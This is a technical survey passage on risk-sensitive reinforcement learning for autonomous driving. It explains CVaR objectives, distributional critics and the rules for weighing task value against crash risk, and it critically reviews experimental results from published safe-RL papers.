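$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=F^{-1}(1-\alpha),\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

The value at risk (VaR) is the cost at the threshold of the worst fraction α of drives. It stays the same whether the drives beyond that threshold end in a scrape or a head-on collision, whereas CVaR averages the costs of those drives. When outcomes are measured as returns instead of costs, the worst drives are in the lower tail, so the CVaR integral runs from 0 to α.

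Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this integral in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* because it also works for costs that take only a few values. Other papers define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the value at risk. The two definitions agree for continuous costs but not for crashes. Suppose a crash costs 1 and happens on 1% of drives, and α is 0.05. The value at risk is 0, and since every drive costs at least 0, the second definition averages over all drives and gives 0.01. The worst 5% of drives consist of the 1% with a crash and 4% without, so the correct CVaR is 0.2.

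### Critics that predict a distribution

Estimating CVaR requires a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future returns or costs after an action. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean.

The simplest kind assumes that the distribution is Gaussian and predicts its mean and variance. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) does this for returns. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does it for costs. The mean $Q$ has the usual bootstrapped target. The variance $V$ has one too, where primes mark the next state and action:

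$$V(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r^2+2\gamma r\,Q'+\gamma^2(V'+Q'^2)\big]-Q(s,a)^2 .$$

With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ as the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the CVaR of a Gaussian cost is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma .$$

At α = 0.05 this is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. For returns, the second term is subtracted.

A crash cost of 0 or 1 is far from Gaussian, so the formula can be badly wrong even when the mean and variance are exact. The Gaussian critic overestimates the risk when crashes are rare, giving 0.066 instead of the true 0.02 at a crash probability of 0.1%. It underestimates the risk when crashes are frequent, giving 0.44 instead of 0.8 at a probability of 4%.

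Tang and colleagues also print a different factor, $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, which is 0.79 at α = 0.02 instead of the correct 2.42. If their code follows the printed formula, their most cautious policy was about as risk-averse as one that optimizes the true CVaR over the worst half of outcomes.

A quantile critic makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. It predicts the cost at several levels, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes do not exceed. In the training loss for the 90% level, a prediction that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where about 10% of outcomes lie above it. Averaging the predictions for the highest levels gives the CVaR.

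A cost critic with too few quantile levels can miss rare crashes. The main algorithm in Tetteh and Fleming uses cost critics with 16 evenly spaced levels, the highest at about 97%. If the crash probability is below 3%, the true quantile at all 16 levels is zero. The smoothed loss that such critics use can produce values above zero, but these are not exact quantiles. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) instead uses a network that takes the level as an input, so it can estimate the quantile at any level in the tail. Its estimates at the 99.9% level still depend on how many crashes were in the training data.

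### A price for crashing

Suppose a car at the yield line can turn now or wait. Turning returns 10, or −100 if the car crashes, which happens with probability $p$. Waiting returns 8. If $p\le\alpha$, the worst fraction α of turns contains all the crashes, and the rest of it consists of successful turns:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{turn})=\frac{-100\,p+10\,(\alpha-p)}{\alpha}=10-\frac{110\,p}{\alpha}.$$

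The policy turns whenever this exceeds 8, or equivalently when $p<\alpha/55$. If heavier traffic lengthens the wait and lowers the return from waiting from 8 to 5, the policy turns whenever $p<\alpha/22$. It now accepts a crash probability two and a half times as high, although a crash is no less harmful.

| Return from waiting | Highest tolerated crash probability, α = 1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
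| 8 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 1,100 |

The column for α = 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the CVaR over all outcomes is the mean. A smaller α divides every threshold by the same factor. Raising the crash penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning can have the same effect. At α = 0.05 and $p\le\alpha$, the CVaR of turning equals its expected return with a crash valued at −2,190 instead of −100. Like a penalty, the CVaR objective gives a crash a finite negative value and trades it off against delay.

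If $p$ exceeds α, turning scores −100, so the policy waits as long as waiting is better than crashing. Under that condition, α acts as a ceiling on $p$. But even α = 0.02, a cautious setting in the published experiments, would allow one crash in 50 turns, which is too many for a public road. Setting α close to zero doesn't help either, because any positive crash probability then counts as a certain crash and the car never turns.

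Tang and colleagues' driving experiments show both effects. They trained one policy for all levels of caution by giving it α as an input, which they drew at random for each drive and then held fixed. They tested two simulated scenarios, an unprotected left turn and a merge. The policy received −50 for a collision, between 10 and 60 for completing the manoeuvre, depending on speed, and 0 for never completing it. They had first tried ordinary collision penalties as large as −1,000, but policies trained with those penalties often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

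In the left turn, the policy had no collisions in 100 trials at α = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3. It still had none when the traffic was faster and denser than in training, and it completed every turn. PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm with no risk term, collided in 15% to 49% of the trials in the changed traffic.

In the merge, however, the more cautious policies collided less mostly because they completed fewer merges. In changed traffic, the policy at α = 0.02 collided in at most 1% of trials but completed only 1% to 7% of its merges. At α = 0.6, it completed 70% to 94% and collided in up to 2%. DDPG, the risk-neutral algorithm the method builds on, completed 95% to 99% and collided in 1% to 5%.

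Comparing α = 0.02 with α = 1 makes the benefit of risk aversion look larger than it is. At α = 1 the method should maximize the same expected return as DDPG, yet in the training traffic it collided in 15% of left turns while DDPG had no collisions. Some of that difference must come from how the method is trained rather than from its lack of risk aversion. The effect of α carried over without retraining to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, where the left-turn collision rate rose from 0% at α = 0.2 to 24% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.

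### A limit on the worst costs

WCSAC requires the CVaR of the cost to stay at or below a limit $d$. *GIN* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a driving method on WCSAC. As the paper describes it, WCSAC amounts to Lagrangian training with the CVaR, a tail average, in place of the mean.

Unlike the CVaR of the return, this is a real limit. If the return from waiting drops from 8 to 5, the permitted crash probability does not change. But for a binary crash cost with $p\le\alpha$, the worst fraction α contains all the crashes, and

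$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{p}{\alpha}\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\le\alpha d .$$

With α = 0.05 and $d=0.1$, this is the same limit as an expected-cost budget of 0.005.

The result also holds when crashes differ in cost. If at most a fraction α of drives have a cost above zero, the worst fraction α includes all of them, and the CVaR is $\mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$. For rare violations, a CVaR constraint therefore has all the weaknesses of an expected-cost budget.

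A CVaR constraint does change the training signal. Suppose the policy crashes on 2% of drives and each crash has a cost of 1. The mean cost of 0.02 is below a budget of 0.1, so a multiplier based on expected cost falls. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.4, so a CVaR-based multiplier rises. A designer could also make the expected-cost multiplier rise by setting its budget to 0.005, but the excess would be 0.015 instead of 0.3, so the multiplier would need a learning rate 20 times as high to rise as fast.

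A Gaussian critic changes the limit again. With exact estimates of mean and variance, the Gaussian formula reaches 0.1 at a crash probability of about 0.22%, less than half of the 0.5% that the true CVaR permits. A designer who sets α and $d$ therefore cannot calculate the permitted crash rate without knowing which critic the algorithm uses.

### Estimating a tail from few crashes

Keswani and colleagues derive how errors in a quantile critic affect the estimated CVaR. Let $e$ be the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles over all levels. Even if the entire error lies in the worst fraction α, the mean squared error there is at most $e^2/\alpha$. The estimated CVaR is thus off by at most

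$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{\alpha}} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $e = 0.02$, the bound is 0.089, so a policy that appears to meet a limit of 0.1 could have a true CVaR of 0.189.

The same paper compares this with an expected-cost constraint. If the critic's mean is at most 0.1, the true CVaR could be as high as (0.1 + 0.02)/0.05 = 2.4. Most of this gap comes from using the same limit for the mean and the tail. If the expected-cost limit is 0.005, the equivalent for rare crashes, the bound falls to 0.5. The rest of the gap comes from the critic's error, which the expected-cost bound divides by α instead of $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

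Neither bound gives the size of $e$, and nobody can measure it well from data with few crashes. Yoo and colleagues point out that when only collisions produce a cost, WCSAC's estimated variance shrinks and its CVaR moves close to the mean. To make the cost less sparse, they use a second network to predict the paths of surrounding vehicles, and add a cost when the predicted movements indicate a risk of collision. The limit then also covers predicted conflicts, which are more frequent than crashes but depend on the predictions being right.

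Keswani and colleagues avoid part of the problem by updating the multiplier λ from observed costs. They compute the CVaR of costs over the most recent training drives and raise λ if that CVaR exceeds the limit, so a critic that underestimates the tail cannot keep the penalty low by itself. The critic still determines which actions the actor learns to avoid. And if one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash, about 90% of 100-drive batches contain no crash, so λ usually falls.

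### Time inconsistency

Under CVaR, unlike under the mean, a plan that is best at the start of a drive can stop being best halfway through, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose one drive in ten includes a dense intersection, where turning returns 10, or −100 with probability 0.002, and waiting returns 8. All other drives return 10. Seen from the start, the probability of a crash is 0.0002, so with α = 0.05 the plan to turn has a CVaR of

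$$10-\frac{110\times0.0002}{0.05}=9.56 .$$

The worst 5% of drives all include the intersection, so the plan to wait has a CVaR of 8, and turning is better. But when the car reaches the intersection and the policy applies the same α to the rest of the drive, turning has a CVaR of 10 − 110 × 0.002/0.05 = 5.6, and waiting is better.

An equivalent formula for CVaR explains why:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_b\Big\{\,b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,b-R)\big]\Big\}.$$

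For a fixed threshold $b$, only returns below $b$ count against a policy. Whether a drive ends below $b$ depends partly on the return already collected, so a policy that maximizes the CVaR of whole drives may have to consider that return as well as the current traffic. Adding the collected return to the state makes this possible, much as adding the remaining cost budget did for limits on every drive.

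Tang and colleagues discuss a related mistake, which is to train an ordinary distributional critic and then choose the action with the best α-percentile at each moment. The critic predicts returns under the original policy from the next step on, and that policy may undo the cautious action. They therefore train the policy itself on CVaR. Their objective averages the CVaR of future returns over the states the policy visits, so it may differ from the CVaR of returns over whole drives.

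A safety limit with the same α can therefore permit different behaviour depending on where the calculation starts. In the example, the limit is stricter when applied at the intersection.

### Chance in traffic and ignorance in the model

A distributional critic can describe two very different kinds of uncertainty, but it normally learns only aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the traffic itself. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, each of the other vehicles randomly yields, ignores the car or accelerates when the car comes near, and the policy cannot observe which it will do. More training data give a better estimate of how often each response happens, but the outcome of a particular turn remains uncertain. The critic learned this uncertainty well enough that its estimated standard deviation rose sharply when the car was in the path of an oncoming vehicle and fell as it completed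 the turn.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. If the training data contain no left turns in fog, the critic still outputs a cost distribution for one. That distribution may be narrow, close to zero and completely wrong. Its CVaR will then be low, and a risk-sensitive objective will offer no protection because the predicted distribution leaves out the danger.

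A common way to detect uncertainty caused by limited data is to train an ensemble of critics that start from different parameters. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful but may differ where data are scarce. Keswani and colleagues train such an ensemble only for rewards, adding random noise to the updates to keep the critics from becoming alike. The same noise made their cost critic unstable, so they use a single one, and the safety constraint contains no measure of uncertainty from limited data.

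OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), the main algorithm in Tetteh and Fleming, has an ensemble of three cost critics. While collecting data, it subtracts their disagreement from the estimated tail cost, which encourages the policy to try actions whose cost is uncertain. This makes sense in a simulator, where a violation is harmless and provides information. On a road, a cautious method would add the disagreement instead. Even then, agreement among the critics would be weak evidence of safety, because critics trained on the same drives can all miss the same hazard.

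### When training can control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether constraints on mean cost leave a dangerous tail in practice, using Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each episode had up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. They called a policy tail-safe if that average was at most 25.

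Five standard algorithms produced no tail-safe policies on three navigation tasks. The tail cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, and in many cases the mean was too high as well. CPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, was the clearest case of a mean hiding a high tail cost. On PointGoal1, where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, its mean cost was 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. Its return was also only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

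They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint in 38 training runs:

- one critic estimated whether a violation lay ahead, and the policy maximized reward only where it predicted none;
- the state included the remaining cost budget;
- the multiplier responded to the worst recent episodes;
- a quantile critic estimated the tail cost of each action.

On PointGoal1, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130, so the policies got worse at the task without becoming safe. A robot that stood still away from the hazards would presumably incur no cost, so it seems that a safe policy exists but training did not find it.

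OQ-SAC did much better on four locomotion tasks than on four navigation tasks. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated animal or walker incurs a cost for every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of these tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its tail cost was 0, while an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm averaged 597. On the navigation tasks, OQ-SAC was never tail-safe. Its multiplier was fixed by hand for each task, so training did not raise the penalty when the cost was too high.

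CVaR was apparently not responsible for the success in locomotion. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail estimate with the mean but kept the other parts, the policies were still tail-safe in every run on the two tasks they checked. A lower expected-cost target also worked in single runs. With a target of 10 instead of 25, the Lagrangian algorithm became tail-safe on HalfCheetah, although its return was 1,693 compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. This fits the calculation for binary costs, where a CVaR constraint is equivalent to a tighter expected-cost budget. Their version of WCSAC, with a Gaussian critic and a fixed multiplier, was tail-safe on two locomotion tasks, but its return on one of them, Ant, was −683.

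Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the policy can often complete an episode that is both safe and rewarding. All of OQ-SAC's episodes on HalfCheetah were safe and had high returns, but only 7% were safe on PointButton1, a navigation task. A runner can stay under a speed limit and keep running, whereas a robot may have to pass close to hazards to reach its goal. The unprotected left turn is more like the navigation tasks, because the car has to cross the oncoming lane to complete it.

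This explanation rests on an association across eight tasks, and all the successes were in locomotion. An attempt to test it by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1 used one run per setting and found no tail-safe policy. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within the limit, but the worst ten averaged 116, so the six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177, about seven times the limit.

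Keswani and colleagues report better results for Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the same limit of 25. Its mean cost was below the limit on all ten tasks. On seven of them, it had the lowest mean cost of the six methods compared, including one tie with WCSAC. But these figures are means over 30 test episodes per run, so they do not show whether the worst episodes were within the limit. Results for the same kind of algorithm also vary widely between papers. On PointGoal1, the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic had a mean cost of 20 in Keswani and colleagues' paper and 48 in Tetteh and Fleming's.

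Only one test in that paper involved driving. It used MetaDrive roads assembled at random from straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts, with the usual binary cost and a limit of 0.1. No method met the limit, though Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic settled at the lowest average cost. The paper attributes the remaining violations to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. The experiment cannot confirm this because it does not separate unavoidable collisions from those a better policy would have prevented.

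Results were more encouraging in a comparison of several values of α on a task with the looser limit, where a smaller α lowered the average cost during training while returns stayed competitive.

### Where tail measures help

CVaR provides information that the mean does not when costs occur on more than a fraction α of drives and vary in size. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends too close to the vehicle in front. One policy is too close for 1 second on every drive. Another is too close for 0.5 seconds on 95% of drives and for 10.5 seconds on the other 5%. Both average 1 second, so they either both meet an expected-cost budget or both exceed it. With α = 0.05, their CVaRs are 1 and 10.5 seconds.

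A risk measure can also be used to adjust caution when another component enforces safety. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, trained a quantile critic for merging and crossing at intersections with a blocked view. The driver or designer can change how much weight the policy gives to bad outcomes without retraining it. A separate check replaces any action that would be unsafe under worst-case assumptions. The policy needed 83% fewer of these interventions than a rule-based one, with a slightly longer average crossing time. None of the tested policies collided, including those without a distributional critic, so the safety came from the check and its assumptions.

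*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) goes further and writes the hard requirement itself as a risk-sensitive criterion. The system has a finite number of states, some of which are safe. For a state $x$ and the chosen actions, let $h(x)$ be the probability that the next state is also safe. The probability of staying safe for $n$ steps can then be written as

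$$\mathbb{E}^{*}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}h(x_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}^{*}\Big[\exp\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log h(x_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{*}$ is an average over transitions that are restricted to safe states and rescaled to sum to one. The expected exponential of a sum is a classical risk-sensitive objective. Over many steps, this probability shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest Λ.

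The system never leaves the safe states if Λ = 1, but eventually leaves them if Λ is any lower. At Λ = 0.999, about 37% of runs are still safe after 1,000 steps.

Unlike the CVaR of the return, this criterion contains no task reward, so no gain in task performance can offset a crash. A policy with Λ = 1 ranks above every policy with a smaller Λ, regardless of delay. Separate sets of actions handle safety and the task. The emergency action protects safety and is chosen assuming the worst regular action that could accompany it. The regular action then minimizes the average task cost, calculated as if the system always remained safe.

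The guarantee of permanent safety depends on several assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite, and the designer knows which states are safe.
- The system can move between any two safe states without leaving the safe set, under every policy.
- Every action leaves at least some chance of a safe next state, and training keeps trying every combination of actions in every safe state.
- Every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the next state safe with certainty, whatever the regular action is.

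The guarantee depends mostly on the last assumption. The designer would have to exclude in advance every state in which a crash has not happened yet but no action can prevent it. This requires already knowing at least some of the feasible set, which is often the hardest part of the problem. Lin and colleagues also state that the guarantee covers only the exact policy at the end of infinitely long training, without further exploration. It does not cover the training period or a policy after any finite amount of training.

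The experiments use small models with a suitable built-in emergency action. In a grid of 25 cells with three hazards, a "Shield" mode cancels any move into a hazard but makes movement less reliable. The second model is a simplified version of a simulated car task, with 169 safe states and one unsafe state. Over 100 training runs per model, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero within 60 decisions, while two methods based on learned feasibility had high violation rates. The zero probability was calculated rather than estimated from a limited number of drives. However, the algorithm only had to learn when to use a mode that the designers had already made safe, and the car model does not satisfy the assumption about moving between all safe states.

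## How a task critic and a risk critic are combined

Lin and colleagues' algorithm could use an emergency mode that its designers had already made safe. A car in ordinary traffic rarely has such a mode, so it needs a rule for weighing the risk critic's estimate for each action against the task critic's. Researchers have used four kinds of rule, which can lead to different actions from the same estimates.

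### Training the risk critic

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a binary cost and end each run at its first violation. Their risk critic, which they took from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), satisfies

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

$Q_{\text{risk}}$ is 1 if the current state is a violation, and otherwise it is the discounted average of the next value. The factor $(1-c_t)$ stops the count after the first violation, so the value stays between 0 and 1 regardless of how long the violation lasts. With $\gamma=1$, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability that a violation ever occurs.

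The risk critic learns this value by bootstrapping, as the task critic does, but it has few collisions to learn from. If one stored transition in 100,000 shows a collision, only about one in 390 random batches of 256 transitions will contain one. A critic that outputs zero everywhere would fit nearly all the other batches perfectly. After a collision appears in a batch, the critic needs further updates to carry the information back to decisions made seconds earlier.

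Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore collected data before the main training by causing violations on purpose. In the navigation tasks, for example, they steered a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. Depending on the task, 2% to 17% of the recorded transitions contained a violation. Without pretraining on this data, the method performed much worse. A developer can also stage car crashes in a simulator, but the critic then learns from simulated crashes, which may differ from real ones.

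The selection of data can also bias the estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEA-RRL, a variant of Recovery RL, and keeps only the 100 transitions before each violation. This is harmless if an action always has the same result, but in traffic the result may vary. Suppose an action leads to a crash in one attempt out of 100. If the selection keeps that attempt and only nine of the safe ones, the critic learns a risk of 10% instead of 1%.

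*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) uses a critic that estimates the lowest safety margin over the rest of the run, which is negative if any violation occurs. This replaces predicting a sum of future costs, which the paper describes as a high-variance target that slows learning.

### Weighting risk against return

Suppose a car on a slip road has three options for joining the main road, and the risk threshold ε is 0.1.

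| Action | $Q_{\text{task}}$ | $Q_{\text{risk}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead of an approaching car | 10 | 0.30 |
| Merge behind it | 8 | 0.08 |
| Stop | 2 | 0.01 |

A weighted sum scores each action by $Q_{\text{task}}-\lambda Q_{\text{risk}}$. Merging ahead scores highest until λ reaches 2/0.22, or about 9.1. Merging behind scores highest from there to about 86, and above that the car stops.

This choice does not depend on the threshold ε. At λ = 20, merging behind has the highest score, 6.4. If another vehicle then closes the space behind, merging ahead scores 4 and stopping scores 1.8, so the car merges ahead at a risk of 0.30.

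In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe, and that larger penalties do no harm. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. Their analysis concerns systems in which a controller can avoid failure altogether, so it does not contradict the merge example, where a large λ makes the car stop. If merging behind had exactly zero risk, no λ would make stopping better. In traffic, nearly every useful action carries some risk, so a high λ reduces performance.

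SafeDQN, the method in *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022), uses a weighted sum of the task and risk critics to choose among lane changes and target speeds. The paper prints the sum with a plus sign, but collision costs are positive, so the sign has to be a minus, as in the paper's own formula for a penalized reward. SafeDQN is supposed to learn the risk weight λ, but λ starts at 100 and the published settings allow it to fall by at most 1 during training.

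In a simulated left turn, SafeDQN had no crashes in its reported test drives, while PPO crashed in 8% and earned a slightly lower return. Schmidt and colleagues first discarded policies with higher crash rates, so these figures come from selected points in training. In a highway merge, SafeDQN also had no crashes, but its average return was only 5. Reaching the goal is worth 100, so it probably completed few merges. On an open stretch of highway, it crashed in 18% of drives.

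### Switching to a recovery policy

Recovery RL trains two policies. The task policy maximizes return and ignores safety. The recovery policy minimizes $Q_{\text{risk}}$ and takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action with risk above ε.

In the merge, the task policy proposes merging ahead. The risk of this action, 0.30, exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the recovery policy takes over and stops the car. Merging behind would have passed the check, but the task policy didn't propose it.

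Further training can improve this, because Recovery RL records the outcome of the recovery action as if the task policy's proposed action had produced it. The task critic's value for merging ahead therefore falls from 10 towards 2, the value of stopping, and the task policy learns to propose merging behind. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

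For the recovery policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested both a neural network that outputs an action directly and a planner. The planner uses a learned model of the robot's movements to look several steps ahead and picks the plan with the lowest total $Q_{\text{risk}}$. It worked much better than the network in the tasks where the robot had to lift an object, possibly because planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

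In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert takes over instead. The trigger combines the predicted probability of a violation with the model's uncertainty. Li, Yu and colleagues object in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) that switching rules based on uncertainty often depend on the scenario and on a manually chosen threshold.

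### Masking risky actions

Masking removes every action with a risk above ε and then picks the remaining action with the highest task value. In the merge example, it removes merging ahead and chooses merging behind. Unlike switching, it doesn't first have to learn which proposals the check will reject.

Masking is simple with three actions, but acceleration and steering are continuous, so Li and colleagues consider it largely confined to discrete actions. Srinivasan and colleagues instead sample actions from the policy until one passes the check. If 1% of the policy's actions pass, this takes 100 draws on average. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, describe taking the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

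The choice of replacement action matters as much as the mask. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a blocked action in its driving experiments with the permitted action that has the lowest risk. In the merge, that action is stopping, so this mask has the same result as switching.

### Dividing the task value

The fourth rule divides the task value by a growing function of risk, such as $\exp(\kappa Q_{\text{risk}})$. With κ = 5 the scores are

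$$\frac{10}{e^{1.5}}\approx2.2,\qquad \frac{8}{e^{0.4}}\approx5.4,\qquad \frac{2}{e^{0.05}}\approx1.9,$$

so the car merges behind. It does so for any κ between about 1 and 20.

Doubling every task value leaves this choice unchanged, whereas a weighted sum would need twice the λ to preserve it. Subtracting a constant can change the choice. Subtracting 12 from the task values 10, 8 and 2 gives −2, −4 and −10, and the scores become −0.45, −2.7 and −9.5. Merging ahead now wins, and it still wins if κ is raised. Dividing a negative number by a larger factor brings it closer to zero, so a higher risk improves the action's score. An action with a task value of −10 and a risk of 0.30 even beats one with −8 and 0.01, although it is worse in both respects.

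Negative task values are common. They occur, for example, when the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, which is the reward Thananjeyan and colleagues use in their lifting tasks. A designer can add a constant to make all values positive, but the choice of action then depends on that constant.

Zhou and colleagues use division during training and call it objective suppression. Their reasoning starts from hindsight. If a violation follows a given step, the update at that step should reduce risk, and if none follows, it should increase return. Switching fully between these two goals makes the updates noisy, so Zhou and colleagues weight them by estimated probabilities instead. The policy update uses

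$$e^{-\kappa\sum_i Q_i}\,Q_{\text{task}}-\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^2,$$

where $Q_i$ is the risk critic for the $i$-th kind of violation and $w_i$ its weight. The exponential stands in for the probability that no violation follows. For a single risk of 0.30, κ = 1 gives 0.74, close to the true 0.70, but κ = 5 gives 0.22 and therefore exaggerates the danger.

The second term can correct the failure that occurs with negative values if its weight is large enough. In the shifted merge with κ = 5, $w$ has to exceed about 27 before merging behind ranks above merging ahead. Zhou and colleagues derive the rule by requiring $Q_i\le\varepsilon$ for every state and action the policy can reach. But ε no longer appears in the update, and nothing raises the weights if the requirement is violated.

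### How discounting shifts the threshold

A risk threshold looks like a limit on the probability of a crash, but with $\gamma<1$ it isn't one. At ten steps per second and $\gamma=0.9$, a certain crash 2.2 seconds ahead has a risk value of

$$0.9^{22}\approx0.098,$$

which is below a threshold of 0.1. It counts for as much as an 11% chance of a crash at the next step.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets discounted risk as the exact probability that a violation would occur before the drive ended, if the drive had probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step. At $\gamma=0.9$ and ten steps per second, such a drive would last one second on average.

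The estimated risk of the certain crash first exceeds the threshold 2.1 seconds before impact. If the car then brakes at 7.6 m/s², the strongest braking in Fan and colleagues' study, it can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle only if it was travelling below about 115 km/h. At 4 m/s², as on a slippery road, the limit is about 60 km/h. Both figures assume that braking starts instantly.

A policy can also pass the check at every step and still be dangerous. For example, a policy with a constant 1.2% chance of crashing per step always has a risk value of about 0.098, so it never triggers the threshold, but it has a 70% chance of crashing within 100 steps.

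The settings in Recovery RL give even less warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and ε for each task, and with their values the estimated risk exceeds the threshold only two to eight steps before a violation that is certain to happen. That may be enough for a simulated robot that can stop within one step, but at ten steps per second it would give a car 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

Raising γ to 0.99 extends the range for detecting an inevitable crash to almost 23 seconds. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues increased γ too far, high risk values spread over so much of the navigation area that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Lowering ε instead makes the rule oversensitive to immediate danger. Catching an inevitable crash five seconds ahead at $\gamma=0.9$ requires a threshold of about 0.005, and even a 0.6% chance of a crash at the next step exceeds that.

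### The policy behind the estimate

The risk of an action depends on what the car does afterwards. Merging ahead may carry a risk of 0.30 if the car then keeps accelerating, but only 0.05 if it brakes when the gap narrows. A threshold of 0.1 blocks the merge in the first case and permits it in the second.

In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues estimate the risk of the combined policy, which is the task policy plus the recovery policy's interventions. Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead describe the method as estimating the risk of the task policy alone. They argue that this makes it too cautious, because an untrained task policy crashes in many states from which a competent driver could recover. The risk check then keeps the policy out of those states, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

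DEA-RRL estimates the risk of the recovery policy. In Safety Gym's PointGoal1 task, it earned a return of 14.1 and violated the safety condition in 3.5% of tests, while Recovery RL earned 1.2 and violated it in 7.8%. On CarGoal1, DEA-RRL's return was again far higher, but it violated the safety condition more often, in 9.1% of tests compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL. When the researchers attached each method's safety mechanism to an already trained policy for a four-legged robot, Recovery RL's mechanism took over in 99% of steps and DEA-RRL's in 78%.

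Estimating the risk of an action followed by the recovery policy permits more actions, but it limits the overall probability of a crash less. Suppose every action has a 1% chance of causing an immediate crash and otherwise leaves the car in a state from which recovery is certain. Each action then has a risk of 0.01, even without discounting, and is allowed under a threshold of 0.1. Over 100 such actions, the probability of a crash is 63%. The estimates leave out this accumulated risk because each one assumes that the recovery policy takes over right after the action.

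SafeDQN has a similar mismatch. Its risk critic assumes that the car takes the least risky action at every later step, but the car follows the weighted sum. The critic can therefore underestimate the risk of the policy that drives the car. Schmidt and colleagues also trained a version in which both critics assume the weighted sum. It oscillated less, but on the open highway it crashed in 38% of drives instead of 18%.

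### Errors near the threshold

If the critic overestimates the risk of merging behind by 0.03, its estimate is 0.11 and a mask makes the car stop. If it underestimates the risk of merging ahead by 0.21, the car merges ahead. The second error is the dangerous one, and masking can make it more likely.

Drawing actions until one passes the risk critic also tends to find actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose the risk limit is 0.1, every available action has a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each draw then has a 2.3% chance of passing, so at least one of 100 draws passes about 90% of the time. A real critic makes similar errors for similar actions, which should reduce the effect but not remove it.

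Schmidt and colleagues measured how well their risk critic classified actions. In the left turn, 96% of the actions that caused an immediate crash scored above a chosen threshold, and 97% of the actions above that threshold caused an immediate crash. In the highway merge, the figures were 87% and 88%. On the open highway, only 21% of the high-risk actions led to an immediate crash.

These figures cover only crashes directly after the action, so they do not show whether the critic detects danger seconds ahead. The second figure also depends on how common crashes are in the data. If one action in 100,000 causes a crash, and the critic flags 96% of those actions but also 0.1% of safe ones, only about 1% of the actions it flags cause a crash.

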